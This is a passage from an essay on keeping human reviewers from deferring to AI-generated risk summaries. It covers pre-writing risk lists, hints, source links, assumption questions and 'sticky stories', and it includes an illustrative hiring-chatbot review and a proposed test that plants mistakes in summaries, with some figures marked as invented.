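The simplest safeguard is for the reviewer to write down the risks she can think of before she opens the summary, as Daniel did. She can't copy what she hasn't seen, and she will notice if the summary is missing a risk on her list.

Her list also helps identify what the summary contributed. Researchers often measure reliance by whether people accept an AI's answer, but Ibrahim and colleagues point out that this doesn't separate people who relied on the AI from people who already agreed with it. If a risk is in both the summary and the finished review, only an earlier list can show whether the reviewer thought of it herself.

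*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) supports hiding the AI's answers at first. In the study, people answered 122 difficult questions. Seeing a model's answers made them much more accurate where the model was right, but gave them no meaningful gain where it was wrong, and they tended to adopt its mistakes. People who worked on parts of a question without seeing the model's answers did not show this pattern.

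A reviewer with her own list may still defer to the summary. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors diagnosed blood diseases in successive attempts. When a model's output was biased, their second answers often stayed the same or got worse, and showing them the model's reasoning at the third attempt didn't help. A company could therefore ask reviewers to give a reason before they delete anything from their own lists.

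Writing the list might take an hour, and someone who sees no point in it can write three vague lines in two minutes.

### Hints in place of answers

A tool could also give hints instead of listing the risks. For example, it might replace "penalises gaps in employment" with a question about whose work history the model could treat as unusual. The reviewer would then have to work out for herself that carers may have such gaps and how the model could harm them.

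Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, studied how people work after they lose an AI's help. In one of their randomised experiments, 585 people worked on fraction problems. About half had GPT-5 for 11 problems, and then everyone tried three more without it. People who had used the AI solved 71% of the last three, while the others solved 77%.

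Most of the AI users (61%) said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the problems. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as people who never had the AI, and skipped fewer problems than those who had asked for answers (5% against 13%).

But participants chose how to use the AI, and more motivated people may have preferred hints. The groups did about equally well on three easy problems at the start, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. People who had the AI but ignored it went on to solve 89% of problems, more than people who never had it, so people who chose differently probably did differ in some way.

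The teams in the impact-assessment workshops preferred hints on request, but these don't help a reviewer who never asks for them. Hiding a known risk to make a reviewer think harder would also be hard to justify, since applicants would suffer if she missed it. A sensible tool would give hints first, then show the full list of risks before she decided.

### Links to sources and a statement of gaps

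A link from each risk to the passage it came from lets a reviewer check whether the harm involved her model, a related model or a different product. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested links with 308 people, who answered difficult yes-or-no questions after seeing an AI's answer. Adding three links to a bare answer reduced agreement with wrong answers from 78% to 68% and appeared to increase agreement with right ones from 67% to 73%.

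Explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong, so the short explanation that RiskRAG attaches to each risk does not replace a link.

Links also had drawbacks. With them, people spent about half a minute longer on a question when the AI was wrong, and they were more confident in their final answers, even when the AI was wrong. They opened a link in only 22 to 28% of cases. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) reports a preliminary study of 12 students, who also rarely clicked on chatbots' references but were mostly satisfied with the answers. A company could require reviewers to open the sources behind the five risks they rank highest.

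Links can't help a reviewer find a risk that isn't on the list, so the summary also needs to state what the search did not cover. The hiring developer, for example, might read that the program searched ten model cards and ten incidents, that only one incident concerned hiring, and that none of the sources recorded complaints from applicants. She would then know where to look for risks the summary had missed.

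Nobody seems to have tested whether such statements make reviewers look for missing risks. The nearest evidence concerns AI systems that review scientific papers. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested models on 100 errors planted in papers. The models caught the first set too easily, so the researchers had to make the errors harder to find by deleting text, such as a sentence explaining how a study calculated its main measure. People probably also find it harder to notice a gap than a false statement, which is a reason to point gaps out. But if every summary carried the same paragraph about its limits, reviewers would soon skip it.

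### Questions about assumptions

Some tools make users answer a question before they can continue, a step researchers call a cognitive forcing function. In a 2021 study, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that these steps reduced overreliance on AI, but people tended to dislike the ones that worked best.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) compared two such questions in an experiment with 214 people. Each participant checked an AI's plan and draft for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying up meeting minutes. Three of the plans contained a planted error, which carried over into the draft. Participants judged whether the work was ready, answered the question if their group had one, then judged the work again and wrote feedback.

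One group answered the assumptions question, which asked them to choose a step in the plan and work out what the AI had assumed. A second group answered the what-if question, which asked them to pick the most important step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both questions, and a fourth answered neither.

People who got the assumptions question accepted flawed work least often, and people who got the what-if question accepted it most often. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither group differed significantly from people who got no question. So the main result shows that asking about assumptions works better than asking what-if, but not whether it works better than asking nothing.

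An appendix to the paper makes this harder to interpret. After adjustment for differences between people and tasks, accuracy there is 33% with the assumptions question, 52% with no question and 58% with the what-if question, which is the reverse of the main result. People also do better on the tasks with planted errors in this analysis, but worse in the main results. Both reversals would make sense if the analysis had counted mistakes instead of correct answers, and the comments on the figures read as if it had. But the appendix defines the outcome as correct answers, so Ghosh and colleagues would need to clear this up before a company relied on the finding.

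The questions didn't significantly increase the overall mental load of the tasks. People who answered both questions gave higher helpfulness ratings than people who answered only one, but answering both didn't significantly reduce overreliance. Ghosh and colleagues say users found the what-if question more helpful than the assumptions question, but the two ratings didn't differ significantly. In separate interviews with 12 people, six preferred the assumptions question and four the what-if question. A company therefore shouldn't choose a safeguard just because its staff find it helpful.

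One interviewee realised from the assumptions question that the AI's plan favoured one stakeholder's perspective, although the task hadn't asked for that. A risk reviewer needs to notice the same sort of thing. The experiment also let people pick from answers written by GPT-4o, but a reviewer would do better to write her own, because picking one means relying on a model for part of the noticing.

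### Stories for people who see no risks

These safeguards assume that the reviewer is willing to think about risks. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* describes a company where many developers were unwilling to. One data scientist immediately said there were "no responsible AI concerns for this project".

The researchers built a program that writes "sticky stories" about the harm a developer's own system could do. The stories are meant to be concrete, severe, surprising, relevant and different from one another. In one, an algorithm delays repairs to a lift because few people use it, and a disabled employee who depends on it is trapped for hours.

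In the study, 29 practitioners used part of Microsoft's template for assessing AI systems to look for harms in their own projects. They did one task without stories, then a second with either sticky stories or ordinary generated ones.

| | Ordinary stories | Sticky stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on the task without stories | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes on the task with stories | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| New categories of harm found with stories | 0.3 | 1.4 |

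Participants spent some of the extra time reading, so the new categories are better evidence of thinking than the extra time is. Everyone did the task without stories first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the change between tasks. The comparison between the two kinds of story is fairer because the researchers assigned them at random. In a survey two months later, six people who had read sticky stories reported changes to their work, such as stricter checks on data, but only nine participants replied.

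Sticky stories could help someone like Meera, who would otherwise have launched her tool without a review, but they could also distort how she weighs the risks. The program selects the most severe stories and favours surprising ones, but doesn't select for likelihood. The researchers admit that some stories were overly dramatic. Reviewers should probably read the stories while listing risks, then put them away before ranking the risks.

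### A review of a hiring chatbot

Suppose the hiring developer's company wants a chatbot that answers recruiters' questions about CVs and suggests whom to reject. She has half a day to review it, and her manager has the authority to refuse it. (The details and figures of this review are invented.)

She begins with a blank copy of the fairness section of Microsoft's template. It asks which stakeholders the system will affect, which demographic groups to prioritise, and how the system might affect each group. In 40 minutes she writes that the chatbot could:

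1. mark applicants down for gaps in employment;
2. misread CVs by non-native speakers;
3. misstate an applicant's experience;
4. reveal private details, such as an illness;
5. obey instructions that an applicant has hidden in a CV;
6. lead recruiters to stop reading CVs themselves.

She saves the list and shows it to a recruiter, who adds that the chatbot might not recognise foreign qualifications. She waits until after this to open the summary, which has seven entries.

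| Place in summary | Risk | What she does | Place in her final list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Generates offensive text | Adds it near the bottom, because only recruiters will read the answers | 10 |
| 2 | Misstates facts | Keeps it, since it was on her list | 3 |
| 3 | Creates misleading images | Strikes it out, because the chatbot produces only text | – |
| 4 | Discloses personal data | Moves it down, because the same recruiters can already read the CVs | 9 |
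| 5 | Disadvantages non-native speakers | Moves it up, because applicants would never find out | 2 |
| 6 | Answers less accurately about long documents | Adds it, noting that older applicants often have longer CVs | 4 |
| 7 | Scores people without their knowledge | Opens the source, an allegation about another company's tool, and adds it because her company hadn't planned to tell applicants either | 5 |

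The summary included three risks that she and the recruiter had missed, but it omitted four that they had found, including gaps in employment, which she ranks first.

Before settling the order, she asks what assumption put offensive text at the top. If the program works like RiskRAG, the assumption is that a risk matters more if it affects many uses and has already caused incidents. Offensive text meets both criteria, but here the people with the most to lose never talk to the chatbot. She writes down a different rule, which ranks harms first if applicants can't discover or challenge them. Her manager may disagree with the rule but can at least see it.

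She then tests her top risk by submitting 50 CVs twice, once unchanged and once with a two-year gap added. The chatbot suggests rejecting 6 of the originals and 17 of the versions with a gap. The summary's remedy for bias is to instruct the model to treat everyone fairly. She instead asks whether the chatbot should suggest rejections at all, and recommends that it only answer questions.

Her manager reads both lists and the test results, asks why offensive text comes last, and signs the decision, which allows the chatbot to answer questions but not to suggest rejections. It also records which risks the company accepts, why, and when it will review them again. *From Consumption to Reflection* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes building a similar record into AI tools, with short pauses for reflection and a trail of assumptions that an auditor could inspect.

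The review takes four hours, while reading and signing the summary would have taken ten minutes. A company with a hundred uses of AI would need 400 hours to review them all this way. It could reserve the full procedure for uses that affect people's jobs, money or health, but someone would have to think carefully about which ones do.

### Testing for displacement

The company still can't tell from signed reviews whether summaries are displacing its reviewers' judgement. It could find out by planting mistakes in some summaries and seeing who notices. Researchers ran a similar test in an experiment that Sánchez describes, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The least experienced rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the share fell from 82% to 46%.

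For risk summaries, 120 reviewers from one large company or several smaller ones could each review the same three past cases. One summary would contain an added false risk, another would lack a real one, and the third would be unaltered. The company would randomly divide the reviewers into three groups of 40. One would read the summaries straight away, one would write their own lists first, and one would work without summaries. Experts would agree beforehand which risks were real. These results are invented:

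| | Summary first | Own list first | No summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Struck out the planted false risk | 80% | 83% | – |
| Found the real risk missing from the summary | 25% | 55% | 60% |
| Struck out a real risk from the unaltered summary | 5% | 8% | – |

The high figures for the false risk would show only that reviewers were checking what was on the page.

The missing risk is the better test. A simple measure of displacement is:

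displacement = share who find the risk without a summary − share who find it when the summary leaves it out

For people who read the summary first, the difference is 60 − 25 = 35 percentage points. With 40 people in each group, the margin of error gives a range of about 15 to 55 points, so the summaries would almost certainly have kept some people from noticing things they would otherwise have caught. For people who wrote their own lists first, the difference is 5 points, with a range of about −17 to 27. Writing a list first would seem to help, but the company couldn't say it had solved the problem.

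If only 25% of every group found the risk, the summaries wouldn't be to blame, and the company should train its reviewers or involve people who know more about hiring. If 60% of every group found it, there would be no sign of displacement for that kind of risk. If people with the incomplete summary found it more often than people with no summary, the summary's other entries had probably helped them think of it.

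The unaltered summary guards against reviewers distrusting everything, which would lead them to catch all the false risks but also strike out real ones. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) uses clean copies of papers for the same purpose when testing AI systems, and plants errors that range from subtle to blatant. A company should also vary how obvious its planted risks are, since some, such as a warning about images from a text-only chatbot, are easy to spot.

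Past cases are safer to test with than live ones, because no applicant's job depends on an altered summary. The company should also tell its reviewers that it sometimes alters summaries. This may make them more careful than usual, in which case the test would underestimate displacement.

So far the test covers only what reviewers notice. To test how they weigh risks, the company could give half the reviewers a summary that lists a serious risk first and the other half the same summary with that risk last. If 30 of 40 reviewers put the risk in their own top three when it came first, but only 12 of 40 did when it came last (these figures are also invented), many of them would be taking their priorities from the summary's order.

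To test whether reviewers are also losing skill, the company would have everyone review a new case without a summary at the start and another a year later, with each group working in its usual way in between. Suppose all three groups find 60% of the agreed risks at the start. If the group that reads summaries first falls to 45% while the others stay near 60%, its members have probably lost some skill. If all three fall to 45%, the second case was probably harder. If all three stay at 60%, reviewers who miss risks while using summaries can still find them without one, and the company could catch many of those missed risks by changing when reviewers see the summary.
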